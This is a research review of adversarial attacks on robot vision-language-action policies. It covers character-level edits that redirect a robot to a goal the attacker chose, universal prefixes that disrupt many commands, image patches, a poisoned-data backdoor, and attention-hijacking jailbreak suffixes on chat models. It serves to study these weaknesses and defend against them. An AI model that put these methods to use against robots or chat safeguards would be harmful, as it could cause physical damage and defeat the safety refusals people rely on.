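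The bound guarantees that the attack succeeds if it is smaller than the error the goal tolerates in the final state. Suppose the reference run ends with the bowl on the plate and off the stove, and any final state within 0.3 of that one also meets both conditions. A bound of 0.20 then guarantees success. With a bound of 0.57, the attack may still work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The first case is more optimistic than it looks. The growth factor is $\alpha = L_s + L_u L_\star$, where $L_s$ limits how far a difference in state carries over under identical actions, and $L_\star$ measures how strongly the reference behaviour reacts to a change in state. A difference in the position of an untouched bowl carries over in full, so $L_s$ is at least 1. With $L_u = 1$, a growth factor of exactly 1 therefore requires $L_\star = 0$, meaning that the reference behaviour ignores the state. In practice,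 a robot that reacts to the bowl's position can correct its errors, but the formula treats every reaction as a possible source of further error.

Contact between objects is a more serious difficulty, because the derivation assumes that a small change in state or action produces a proportionately small change in what follows. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to one side may miss the rim and leave the bowl on the table. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when contact begins or ends, and they claim the bound only where the motion is smooth. The bound explains why the search uses the robot's own path, but the evidence that the attack works comes from running it.

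### Results in simulation

The table covers nine policies, with results averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The middle columns give the success rates of the two plain commands before any attack.

| Model | Original command works | Attacker's command works | ASR | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
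| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

The attack success rate ranged from 82.8% to 97.5% and exceeded 90% on seven of the nine models. Successful texts differed from the original by 3.4 characters on average. Every model was least vulnerable on the Long suite, which fits with redirection getting harder as a task gains stages, though most of the differences are only a few points. VLA-0 was the most resistant model. It is also the only one that combines several predictions into each action (it uses eight), which may reduce the effect of an edit.

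A policy that tolerates stray words can still be easy to redirect. When Ide and colleagues added two neutral words to Object commands, π0.5's success rate fell by less than one point, yet π0.5 has the highest attack success rate (ASR) in the table.

Averaged over the nine models, the original task failed in 94.5% of eligible episodes and the robot reached the attacker's goal in 93.7%. These two figures were much further apart in the backdoor experiment, at 90% and 57.5%. The search probably accounts for much of the difference between the experiments, because it can try up to 128 texts in an episode and stops when one makes the robot reach the attacker's goal.

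The final test ran each text once, from the same starting state as the search. Several of the policies draw random noise when they choose actions, and for those the random seed was fixed as well. An ASR of 97.5% therefore means the search found a working text in 97.5% of eligible episodes. The test didn't measure how often each text would still work if the noise changed or someone moved the bowl slightly.

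### Tests on a physical arm

Conditions varied more in the hardware experiments. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tabletop tasks with an SO-100, a small arm with five joints and a gripper. They searched for the altered texts on the arm itself and ran each final text 15 times. Between runs, an operator moved the objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to about 15 degrees.

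Success on the original tasks collapsed for all three models. A text found on the arm can therefore keep disrupting its task when the objects move a little. The main hardware result is a drop in success on the original task. This measures disruption, not how often the physical arm completed the attacker's task, and the backdoor trials suggest that the two rates can differ widely.

### The conditions behind the high success rates

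Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted an episode only if the policy completed the original task when given the original command and the attacker's task when given the attacker's command. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the edit, since no text could redirect a robot to a task it cannot do. It also means that the attack only triggers behavior the policy is already capable of in that scene.

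The restriction matters most for weaker policies. If each episode had one attacker's goal, OpenVLA's attack success rate of 91.8% would correspond to between 43% and 64% of all episodes, depending on how often both commands worked in the same episode. For π0.5, the range would be about 84% to 90%.

Reported success rates for the attacker's plain command differ widely. On the Object suite, Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that it worked 97.2% of the time for OpenVLA-OFT and 96.8% for π0.5. In the swapped-command tests by Fei and colleagues and by Xie and Alanwar, both models usually failed to do the new task when the layout indicated the original one. Different choices of goal could explain part of this gap, but goals unlike the training tasks should be harder for a policy to carry out.

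*VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of how these models use text and images, supports the sceptics. It found that changes to a command often had limited influence and that policies tended to stay with the original task. But *Editing the Goal* (2026) reports that replacing the internal features of a single goal word switched a LIBERO-trained π0.5 to another command's task in up to 20 of 20 rollouts. That experiment required access to the model's internals, but it shows that one word can determine the task, at least in some scenes. Puthumanaillam and colleagues likewise traced their attack in π0.5 to the altered name of the destination.

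In every suite, π0.5's rates for the original commands are identical to those that Zhan and colleagues list for its predecessor, π0, and OpenVLA's rates match their list exactly. These rates probably come from earlier publications rather than new runs, with π0's results entered under π0.5. This would not change the ASR, which covers only eligible episodes, but it makes the estimates for all episodes less certain.

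The attacker also needs a great deal of access. The search requires querying the policy with many different texts and repeatedly restarting the same episode, though it does not require the model's weights. The attacker can restore the starting state exactly in simulation, but with a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand before each run.

### What the search for each episode contributes

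Attack text can be much weaker without such a search. In *SABER*, a trained attacker wrote edits for new tasks without first trying several versions on the robot, and π0.5's success rate fell by only 16.7 points, from 96.7% to 80.0%. The drop was 46.7 points on Goal and zero on Object.

SABER's drop counts any failure, while the 97.5% for π0.5 is the share of originally successful episodes that reached a specific end state under attack. Dividing SABER's drop by the original success rate makes the comparison fairer, and gives a loss of about 17% of the episodes that originally succeeded. SABER's goal was also easier, and its edits were larger, averaging about 13 characters across the six models it attacked.

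The attack with the harder goal and smaller edits succeeded much more often, which suggests that searching each case separately makes a large difference. The ablation is more direct evidence, because it keeps the model, the suite and the definition of success the same. Random edits that passed the same checks redirected π0.5 in 11.7% of episodes, while the full search did so in 95.1%.

### Has anyone combined a universal string with a chosen outcome?

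No published work appears to have shown that one fixed string can lead an unmodified robot policy to an end state the attacker chose across many commands. Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not test whether an edit found for one command could redirect another.

A prefix that redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chose would have to meet much stricter conditions than one that only disrupts it. A disruptive prefix may make the arm miss the bowl in one task and knock over a bottle in the next, and both count as successes. A redirecting prefix would have to keep the arm close to one plan from start to finish, whatever the command was. If that plan involved a plate, the prefix could work only in scenes with a plate within reach.

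Attacks on images have come closer than attacks on text. Ye and colleagues optimise one image perturbation for each pair of tasks, then test it on the 10 layouts used in the search and 10 new ones. *TRAP* (2026) aims for similar reuse with a printed patch that redirects VLAs that write out their reasoning before acting. Both attacks are meant to make the robot do a chosen task even when the layout changes, but each perturbation or patch is made for particular tasks. The texture in *UniTexture* works across tasks, but it targets actions rather than completed tasks.

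In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a human operator does the planning. The attack uses a small set of image patches rather than text. Each patch pushes the robot in one direction, and the operator switches between them while watching the robot. The attack was tested on diffusion policies, which turn random noise into movements. The robots reached the attacker's target in 40 of 40 trials on each of four tasks, while a comparison attack never succeeded. The operator could correct each error as it appeared, which a string fixed before the episode cannot do.

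With a backdoor, an attacker can reuse one trigger to produce a chosen outcome. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* made policies carry out a long sequence of actions the attacker had specified, with an average success rate of 58.4%. It depends on poisoned training data, so the result does not show that some string would have the same effect on a policy trained on clean data.

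## Why can one prefix disrupt many different commands?

No published study appears to have traced how a universal prefix affects a robot policy's internal computation, so it is still unknown why one prefix works on many commands. One possible explanation is that all commands pass through the same layers. The prefix may also draw attention away from the command, any strange text may disrupt the policy, or different commands may share weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, image attacks and studies of how newer robot models use language.

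The prefixes that Zhao and colleagues found severely disrupted four VIMA tasks but had little or no effect on most of the others.

### Every command uses the same layers

VIMA processes every command with the same T5 encoder, controller and action heads, and the prefix enters as the same 25 token vectors each time. If the prefix disturbs a layer that one command needs, it can also disrupt other commands, because they need that layer too.

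The untargeted loss makes this easier to exploit, because it rewards any movement of the features away from their normal values. VIMA's position heads choose among 50 × 100 = 5,000 cells on the table, and only the cells on the correct object give a successful grasp. If a prefix shifted every pick position by ten bins along the x-axis, the arm would miss the bowl under one command and the block under another, even though the prefix contained no information about either object. An attacker who wants a particular end state can't rely on a fixed shift like this, because the shift needed would depend on where the objects are.

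In newer models, the shared route from language to movement is narrow. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, in which a language model passes information to a separate network that generates the movement. The paper uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The two runs had different targets, and the effect was measured by how far the arm's predicted path moved towards the target of the run that supplied the values, where 0% means no change and 100% means a complete switch.

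| Model | Best single connection | Best three adjacent connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 50% | close to 70% |
| π0.5 | over 35% | over 70% |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 30% | over 40% |

MolmoBot has 36 such connections. A version trained with only three of them succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. But after the same extra training, a version that kept only layer 24 succeeded in 44.5% of episodes, while one that kept only layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%.

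A string that disturbed these few layers could affect every command. However, the experiments used ordinary commands and images, with no adversarial text. VIMA is also built differently. Its controller uses the encoded command at 11 steps, and no one has reported whether a few of those steps account for most of the command's effect.

Shared layers make a universal prefix possible, but they aren't enough to predict which strings will work or which tasks will fail. A random prefix passes through the same layers as an optimised one and usually does nothing. Pick in Order then Restore uses the same layers as Visual Manipulation, yet the optimised prefix had almost no net effect on Pick in Order then Restore.

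### Can a prefix take attention away from the command?

Attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the prefix comes out of the command's share. Suppose a command has $m$ tokens that all score 0 for relevance, and a prefix has $n$ tokens that all score $s$. The softmax gives the command a share of

$$\frac{m}{m + n\,e^{s}}$$

If a command has 10 tokens, the prefix has 25, and all their attention scores are equal, the command receives 10/35, or 29%, of the attention. Raising each prefix token's score by 2 multiplies the prefix's unnormalized weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and reduces the command's share to about 5%.

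A trained controller probably gives much higher scores to the tokens that matter. If it scored all tokens equally, a random prefix of 25 tokens would take 71% of the attention and should do a lot of harm. The last column of this table shows what happens when one key token in the command scores 5 and the other nine score 0.

| Prefix | Command's share, all command tokens at 0 | Key token's share, key token at 5 |
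|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% |
| 25 tokens scoring 0 | 29% | 81% |
| 25 tokens scoring 2 | 5% | 43% |
| 25 tokens scoring 4 | 0.7% | 10% |

Ordinary stray text barely reduces the key token's share of attention, while a prefix with high scores can almost eliminate it. This would explain why optimised prefixes disrupt commands when random ones often don't, and why longer prefixes do more damage, since each extra token adds to the prefix's total weight. Longer commands should be more resistant, which is consistent with the weak effect on the longer Novel Noun command. With a prefix score of 2 and equal command scores, a 30-token command keeps 14% of the attention, compared with 5% for a 10-token one.

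Losing attention matters because attention produces a weighted average. Let $y$ be the vector that a single attention step would produce from the command alone, $r$ the average of the prefix's own vectors, and $\lambda$ the prefix's share of the attention. The step now produces

$$y' = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,r$$

For two commands that would give $y_1$ and $y_2$, the difference shrinks from $y_1 - y_2$ to $(1-\lambda)(y_1 - y_2)$, provided that $\lambda$ and $r$ are the same for both. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a twentieth of the difference is left. The later layers then receive nearly the same vector whatever the user asked for, which would make the prefix universal.

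Real policies run many attention heads in parallel, so a prefix may take most of the attention in some heads while others still attend to the command. In VIMA, attention to the prefix can also pass on some information about the command, because every token in the T5 encoder attends to every other. In a left-to-right model such as OpenVLA, a prefix that comes before the command carries no information about it, so more of the command's information would be lost when the model attends to the prefix.

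### Evidence from chat models

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) provide the best evidence for attention capture in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes for Google's small chat model Gemma 2, optimising each on a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A string optimised on one instruction can therefore be fairly universal, as in VIMA, although many such strings are not.

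A chat model's input ends with a few fixed template tokens that mark the start of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues then took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, which consistently made the model refuse. Blocking attention to the suffix along other routes did so only occasionally. Most attacks still failed when the researchers blocked the first route but supplied the agreeable opening phrase themselves, so the suffix did more than get the model to start with that phrase.

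A reverse experiment used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. Copying the successful attack's attention outputs at the template tokens into the failed attack made it succeed in most cases. The suffix's effect at those few tokens is thus both necessary and largely sufficient for the attack to succeed.

To measure how much the suffix contributes there, they defined a dominance score. At each layer, the attention output $Y$ at the last template token is a sum of contributions from all earlier tokens. If $Y_{\text{adv}}$ is the part from the suffix, its score is

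$$\hat{D}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\langle Y_{\text{adv}},\, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, so the score is the suffix's share of the output, measured along the output's direction. The scores of all tokens add up to one. For example, if $Y = (4, 0)$ and the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, its score is $12/16 = 0.75$. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including random text, irrelevant facts, formatting requests and hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request's contribution almost vanished.

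More universal suffixes tended to have higher average dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was $\rho = 0.55$ at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. The correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21 and absent in the first and last layers. It also held among attacks that the model refused, so it was not simply a by-product of attacks succeeding.

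A further experiment gives stronger evidence that attention helps cause universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to the GCG loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix, while still optimising on one request. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5.

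No one has shown the same mechanism in a robot policy, and it may not carry over. Refusal is a single type of response, usually determined by the first few words of the model's output, so a suffix that prevents it for one harmful request may well prevent it for another. A robot policy has no single response to target in this way, because the correct movement differs from command to command and the policy must select a new action at every step. But an attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need one, since making the command unreadable to the policy could be enough.

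### What happens when a robot policy can't read the text?

*VLA-Trace* blocks attention in π0.5 and OpenVLA, though without an adversarial prefix. In π0.5, it blocks two routes. One lets the action-generating network attend to the text directly. The other lets text and image tokens exchange information beforehand, so that the image tokens can carry the command's meaning. The table gives success rates in percent. Its last column comes from Zhan and colleagues' tests of π0.5 with a blank command.

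| LIBERO suite | Nothing blocked | Action to text blocked | Text–image exchange blocked | Both blocked | Blank command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.5 | 99.0 | 77.0 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| Object | 99.5 | 98.0 | 71.5 | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| Goal | 96.0 | 96.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Long | 93.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 |

On three of the suites, π0.5 hardly needed direct attention from actions to text. Blocking the exchange between text and image tokens reduced performance on Goal to roughly chance, so the model evidently got the command through the image tokens. A prefix that captured only the direct attention would do little harm on those suites. To be effective, it would have to disrupt the earlier text-image exchange.

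Blocking both routes gave nearly the same results as a blank command in every suite. If a prefix only hid the command from π0.5, success should therefore fall to about 11% on Goal but stay near 72% on Long. A prefix that pushed Long well below 72% would have to be doing further harm. The table shows that text can do this. On Long, blocking only the text–image exchange reduced success to zero, but also cutting off the text from the actions brought it back to 71.5%, so π0.5 did worse with text it had processed without the image than with no text at all.

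In OpenVLA, by contrast, success fell to zero in all four suites when the researchers stopped action tokens from attending to the text. An attack that disrupts this attention could therefore be much more damaging in OpenVLA than in π0.5. However, the blocked text included the fixed question that OpenVLA puts around every command, so the result doesn't show how much success depends on the command itself. *VLA-Trace* also cautions that failures caused by blocking attention may not resemble failures that occur naturally.

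Other findings count against attention capture as the main cause. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tokens contribute little to action generation compared with images, so a prefix has little attention to capture in such policies. In VIMA, rewarding changes to the cross-attention features made 25-token prefixes weaker, even though the controller receives the command through those layers. This test is indirect because the loss rewarded any change in the features, not specifically attention to the prefix.

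### Is unfamiliar text enough to cause failure?

A policy trained on a narrow set of commands may fail whenever its input looks unlike them. If so, one prefix works on many commands because it makes all of them unfamiliar, and the attacker doesn't need a special string. Random code disrupted OpenVLA about as much as an optimised string did, and two neutral words were enough to disable a SmolVLA model.

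Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the LIBERO Object suite. They replaced either the nouns in each command with random ones or the entire command with an unrelated sentence. Two of the four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict what the cameras will show. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the original task.

| Model | Original command | Random nouns | Random sentence |
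|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 |

The random sentence and the random nouns both remove the name of the correct object, but the scene in this suite usually reveals the task anyway. In three of the four models, the random sentence still reduced performance by 32 to 42 points more than the random nouns did. The sentences were ordinary English, so a command can apparently cause failure just by departing from the usual pattern. The random sentence also produced the largest changes in the models' intermediate action predictions.

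This evidence applies less well to a prefix, which leaves the normal command in place. Missing text may be as harmful as strange text. π0.5 did better with a random sentence (64.9%) than it did with a blank command in the separate tests by Zhan and colleagues (51.8%).

The VIMA results are a more serious objection. On the Visual Manipulation, Scene Understanding and Rotate tasks, random prefixes caused almost no failures, while optimised prefixes of the same length made the arm fail most of the time. Both kinds of prefix are gibberish, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference in failure rates.

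Unfamiliarity may do more to explain why some models are fragile. *VLA-Trace* reports that robot training changed the internal representation of text more in π0.5 than in OpenVLA, yet OpenVLA is the one that struggles with reworded commands. This doesn't support the simple idea that training on robot data damages a model's understanding of language and leaves it able to handle only familiar commands. How directly a model's actions depend on the text may matter more than how well it has preserved its original representation of language.

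### What universal image attacks suggest about shared weaknesses

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that in image classifiers, a change in one direction crosses many decision boundaries. The same might be true of robot policies. If so, moving a policy's internal features in such a direction would cause errors under many commands, even if the features started at a different point for each command.

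Several image attacks support this idea. *UniTexture*, from August 2026, covers a plate or a bowl with a texture optimised jointly over all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. Across eight combinations of model, suite and object, each with a single texture for all ten tasks, the average success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. The averages (%) in the following table separate the effect of optimisation from that of an unusual-looking object.

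| Texture on the plate or bowl | OpenVLA | π0.5 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scene | 82.0 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Random noise | 65.5 | 96.8 | 81.1 |
| Optimised for the same suite and model | 41.3 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Optimised for the other suite | 50.0 | 71.5 | 60.8 |
| Optimised for the other model | 45.8 | 94.5 | 70.1 |

Optimising the texture lowered success by about 33 points more than random noise did. The texture for the other suite is the closest parallel to the VIMA prefixes, because the search had not included any of the test tasks. It still lowered success by about 20 points more than noise did. However, both suites used the same plate and bowl, so the visual change was less demanding than a completely new scene.

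The π0.5 results also suggest how one disturbance can affect tasks unequally. The plate and bowl textures in *UniTexture* were designed to push the arm upwards, and on average both did so in all ten tasks of the Spatial suite, but the drop in success varied between tasks. With a plate texture designed to push the arm downwards, π0.5 still succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 33% for the upward push. The downward push was weaker, and it was in the same direction as the arm's normal movement towards an object. A prefix for VIMA could also cause roughly the same internal shift under every command, but cause failure only in tasks that can't tolerate it.

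OpenVLA fits the idea of a shared direction less well. The bowl texture cut its success on Spatial to 25%, but the arm's movements shifted slightly downwards on average, against the attacker's aim. The texture seems to have made the policy unstable without pushing it consistently in one direction. Textures made for π0.5 also worked well on OpenVLA, while those made for OpenVLA barely affected π0.5. Transfer between models may therefore reflect the second model's fragility more than a weakness that both share. The same could be true of the prefixes' transfer to the smaller VIMA.

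Lu and colleagues offer a more explicit theory of transfer between models. They fitted a linear map from the visual features of one model to those of another and found that it accounted for about 65% of the variation. If the map were exact apart from a limited error $\varepsilon$, a change of size $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$ in the first model's features would cause a change in the second model of at least

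$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.5$, a change of 10 and an error of 1, the second model's features must move by at least 4. The guarantee disappears if the map flattens some direction completely, since $\sigma_{\min}$ is then zero. It also covers only the features, not the robot's actions.

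The patches transferred well between related models. A patch optimised on OpenVLA reduced the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO suites from 98.3% to 5.8%. For models trained on one suite each, the average fell from 97.0% to 43.5%. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA, so the two probably have similar features, as the two sizes of VIMA probably do.

Lu and colleagues also tested how much each part of their loss contributed. In this test, they optimised the patch on an OpenVLA model trained on real-robot data. The full method reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 61.5%.

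| Loss used for the patch | OpenVLA-OFT success |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 61.5% |
| Without the term that draws attention to the patch | 62.5% |
| Without the terms that push features away from normal | 85.8% |

The feature terms accounted for most of the damage, while the attention term made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues' losses also push features away from their normal values. The difference between the terms makes shared weaknesses in the features a more likely explanation than attention capture, but it doesn't rule out capture, because a patch optimised only on features might attract attention as a side effect.

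A physical object can have a similar effect on quite different models. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two robot models, π0 and RDT, to optimise the surface of a small sphere, alternating between models and tasks. Placing the sphere in view of the cameras lowered average success across 13 simulated tasks by 31.2% to 39.9%. The baseline scene had no sphere, so part of the drop may come from having an extra ball on the table.

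### Why text may behave differently from pixels

Image attacks show that one disturbance can affect many tasks, but they can't show that text works in the same way. An image perturbation $\delta$ is added directly to the picture $x$. If part of a network responds roughly linearly, with weights $w$, its output becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

The last term is the same for every picture, so a perturbation that pushes the output in a harmful direction for one picture also does so for others, at least until the non-linear parts of the network change its effect.

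A text prefix acts through attention rather than by being added to the command's vectors. The equation for $y'$ gives the resulting change in output as $\lambda(r - y)$. This change depends on the command because both $y$ and the prefix's share of attention, $\lambda$, depend on it. As $\lambda$ approaches one, the output approaches $r$ for every command. A strong universal effect in text may therefore require the prefix to receive a large share of attention, whereas an image perturbation can act directly on pixels.

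An attacker has less freedom with text than with images, since tokens don't allow small changes. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, therefore used different methods for each. For images, they optimised a single pattern with gradients. For text, they masked each word in a caption to measure its importance, inserted the most important words into other captions, and kept those that changed the meaning most across the dataset. The attack then replaces one word of a new caption with one of these words.

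Zhang and colleagues attacked models that match or describe images rather than control robots, but their method assumes that some words have a strong influence in many different sentences. A universal prefix could contain such words, though VIMA's sensitivity to particular combinations of tokens might be just as important.

The comparison is also uneven because the searches for the textures and the sphere covered many tasks, while the search for VIMA prefixes used one command.

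### What the altered destination word shows

For redirection, by contrast, Puthumanaillam and colleagues did look inside the policy. They ran π0.5 on the command with the misspelled "stove", replaced its internal values at one token and layer at a time with those from the unaltered command, and measured how the first few movements changed. This causal trace used one fixed camera image and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

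Restoring the values at the altered destination word stopped the robot from moving towards the plate, while restoring those at ordinary words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The attack worked because the misspelling changed the policy's internal representation of the destination word, so the policy acted as if the user had named another place.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports that nouns play a similar role in unaltered commands. In the early and middle layers, values at the target noun determined which object the model selected. Values at later text tokens carried information about where to reach, and π0.5 also stored this information at image tokens.

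This mechanism is tied to one command. Corrupting the word "stove" has no bearing on a command to put soup in a basket, so the causal trace is no evidence that the same edit would redirect other tasks. A universal prefix leaves the destination word unchanged and would have to act on whatever objects and places each new command names.

One prefix might disrupt many commands if the attacker only wants the robot to fail. A prefix can change the internal vectors of all the words after it, and it might push every object name away from its normal representation. The robot would then go to the wrong object under many commands, though not to one the attacker chose. In VIMA, where commands include pictures of objects, one could look for the same effect in the representations of those pictures.

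### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to stop the rest of VIMA from attending to the prefix. The prefix can affect the robot by changing the command's vectors in the encoder or by supplying its own vectors to the controller. Researchers could block each route separately by setting the relevant attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one.

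| Blocked route | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| Command tokens to prefix, in the encoder | The prefix works by changing the vectors of the command's words and pictures |
| History to prefix, in the controller | The prefix works by taking attention from the command or by supplying harmful vectors |
| Both | This should leave only the 25-place shift in position, which a random prefix also causes |

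If blocking the second route restored the robot's performance, another test could separate the effect of lost attention to the command from the effect of the prefix's content. Researchers would keep the optimised prefix's attention weights but replace its value vectors with those of a random prefix. If the robot still failed, the lost attention would be enough to explain the failure. If it recovered, the content of the optimised prefix's value vectors would be at least partly responsible.

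The idea of a shared direction can be tested with quantities that Zhao and colleagues already compute for their loss. For each command $p$, the prefix moves the controller's output by

$$v_p = D_c(p_a \oplus p, h) - D_c(p, h)$$

If the prefix shifts the output in similar directions for different commands, adding the average shift to the output without the prefix should also disrupt the robot. Testing this on all 13 tasks would show whether the failures are concentrated in the same four. Dissimilar shifts would suggest that the prefix affects each command differently, even if the robot always fails.

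Researchers could easily test whether a prefix works because it is unfamiliar by shuffling its tokens. The shuffled prefix has the same length and the same strange tokens, so it should cause about as many failures if strangeness is the cause. If the failure rate dropped sharply, the order of the tokens must matter. If the shuffled prefix still worked, the cause could instead be individual tokens that have a strong effect on their own, so researchers would also need to test random strings of equally rare tokens.

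Testing whether attention predicts universality in robots would require many more prefixes than the three that Zhao and colleagues' random seeds would give. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 350 suffixes for their correlation. A search on VIMA takes little enough compute that researchers could produce hundreds of prefixes, then measure each one's dominance score at every controller layer and its net effect on every task. Adding an attention reward to half of the searches would also test whether attention causes universality.

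*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines the action-generating network in two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For each layer, it estimates how much the model's training loss would change if the values just after the attention step were replaced with those from an altered instruction. Researchers could adapt this method to look for the layer where a prefix's disturbance first reaches the actions. Because the estimates are approximate, researchers would then need to test the most important layers by restoring the normal values and running the robot.

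## Could such a prefix reach a robot in use?

A universal prefix could reach a robot in use only if several conditions held, and no published study appears to have shown this outside a simulator. The attacker needs a way to put text into the command. They also need the policy's weights, a related model or many trial runs to find the prefix. The prefix must then arrive intact at the policy that moves the arm, but a speech recogniser or a planning model may rewrite it on the way.

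### Control over the command

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can intercept the user's command and add text to it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also let the attacker choose the text, while the robot, the scene and the policy stay fixed. Neither attack includes a way to gain control of the text.

Someone who can change the robot's command often has simpler options than a universal prefix. They could replace the command with an ordinary sentence that asks for something else, or delete it, which is enough to make π0.5 fail most episodes in LIBERO's Goal suite. A universal prefix is mainly useful to an attacker who can add fixed text in advance but can't see or replace what users later ask for.

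Stray text can also get in by accident, as the camera and lighting settings did in LIBERO-Plus.

### Access to the model

An attacker could realistically get a robot model's weights, because some models are openly released. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran all their simulated attacks on publicly released models. When a company builds a product on such a model, attackers have access to a model closely related to the company's private version.

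However, the company will usually fine-tune the model on its own robot and tasks, which may make a prefix found on the public version less effective. No one appears to have measured this for a universal prefix. The closest evidence comes from image attacks and is mixed. When the patches in *TRAP* were transferred to a related version of the same model, their success rate fell from 48.05% to 18.39% for MolmoAct and from 33.10% to 9.20% for InstructVLA. But the patch that Lu and colleagues optimised on OpenVLA remained highly effective on its descendant OpenVLA-OFT.

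Altered commands have worked on fine-tuned models driving a physical arm, but the attackers searched for those commands on the same fine-tuned models. The result shows that the weakness can remain after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a string found before fine-tuning would still work.

Fine-tuning might even make a policy easier to disrupt. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared versions of a Google DeepMind robot model inside a larger planning system. The version with extra training in the test environment did worst, especially on long tasks. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had made it worse at following instructions, including slightly rephrased ones. Such a policy could resist a prefix found on the original model and still be more vulnerable to a new one. Developers could check by measuring the net effect of the same prefixes before and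 after fine-tuning.

Some companies restrict access to the model that moves the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced that developers could use Google's planning model through a public service, but only early-access partners could use the action models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes an action model available only to selected testers. Outsiders can therefore query the planner but can't compute gradients for the action models.

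The search by Puthumanaillam and colleagues requires many trial runs of the policy, but not access to its weights. They acknowledge that assuming an attacker can run these trials may overestimate what the attacker could do to a fully locked-down system.

### Spoken commands

Speech recognition would probably destroy most optimised prefixes. A recogniser turns sound into likely words, but the prefixes found for VIMA consist largely of word fragments, many with no obvious pronunciation. Speech recognition would also remove misspellings like those Puthumanaillam and colleagues used, since "stove" sounds the same however the attacker spells it.

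Ide and colleagues disabled SmolVLA with neutral words that are easy to say and transcribe, so ordinary words like these would reach a robot that takes spoken commands. It is unknown whether a search limited to pronounceable words could find a strong universal prefix.

### Systems that rewrite the request

In many newer robots, a planning model reads the user's request and writes short subtasks for a separate policy that moves the arm. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Physical Intelligence. Users can type or speak, and the system transcribes speech into text. The planner takes the camera images and the request as input, then writes a command such as "grasp the cup". The arm policy receives this command instead of the user's words. The planner writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user says something.

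Hu and colleagues describe such systems with a formula. Without its terms for memory and image processing, and written as a sum, it becomes

$$\pi(a \mid o, I) = \sum_{l} \pi_{\text{arm}}(a \mid o, l)\;\pi_{\text{plan}}(l \mid o, I)$$

Here $I$ is the user's request, $o$ the observation, $l$ the subtask and $a$ the action. The request appears only in the planner's term, so a prefix added to the request can affect the arm only by changing the subtask. If the planner still writes "grasp the cup", the arm policy receives the same text as without the prefix.

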